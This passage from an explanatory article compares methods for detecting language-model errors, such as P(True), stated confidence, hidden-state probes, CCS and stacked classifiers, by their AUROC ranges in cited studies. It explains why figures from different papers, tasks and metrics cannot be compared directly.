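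| P(True) | Token probabilities | 1 | No | Answer or claim | 0.68–0.77, Li and colleagues | The model's own plausible errors |
| Stated confidence | Text | 0–1 | No | Answer or claim | 0.62–0.68, Li and colleagues | Similar numbers for every answer |
| Supervised probe (Azaria and Mitchell) | Hidden states | 0 | Yes | Answer or claim | 0.74–0.81, Li and colleagues | New subjects, formats and languages |
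| CCS | Hidden states | 0, but two passes per claim | Only to decide which end means "true" | Claim | 0.54–0.62, Li and colleagues | Other features that fit its losses |
| Stacked classifier | Token probabilities | About 10 | Yes | Question | 0.63–0.81 for GPT-5.4, Pawar and colleagues | Confident, repeated errors |

Only the figures from Li and colleagues can be compared with one another, because only they come from the same answers and labels. Even for a single method, results can differ greatly between papers. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 in the *Nature* study, 0.760 and 0.712 for the two models in *The Illusion of Progress*, and 0.615 in OpenHalDet.

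Scores for claims and scores for whole answers also come from different tasks. A method with an AUROC of 0.77 on claims from biographies is not necessarily better than one with 0.74 on short answers, because the mix of easy and hard cases differs. Bakman and colleagues mostly report a prediction rejection ratio, on which guessing scores 0 rather than the 0.5 it scores on AUROC, so a ratio of 0.6 can be a better result than an AUROC of 0.6.
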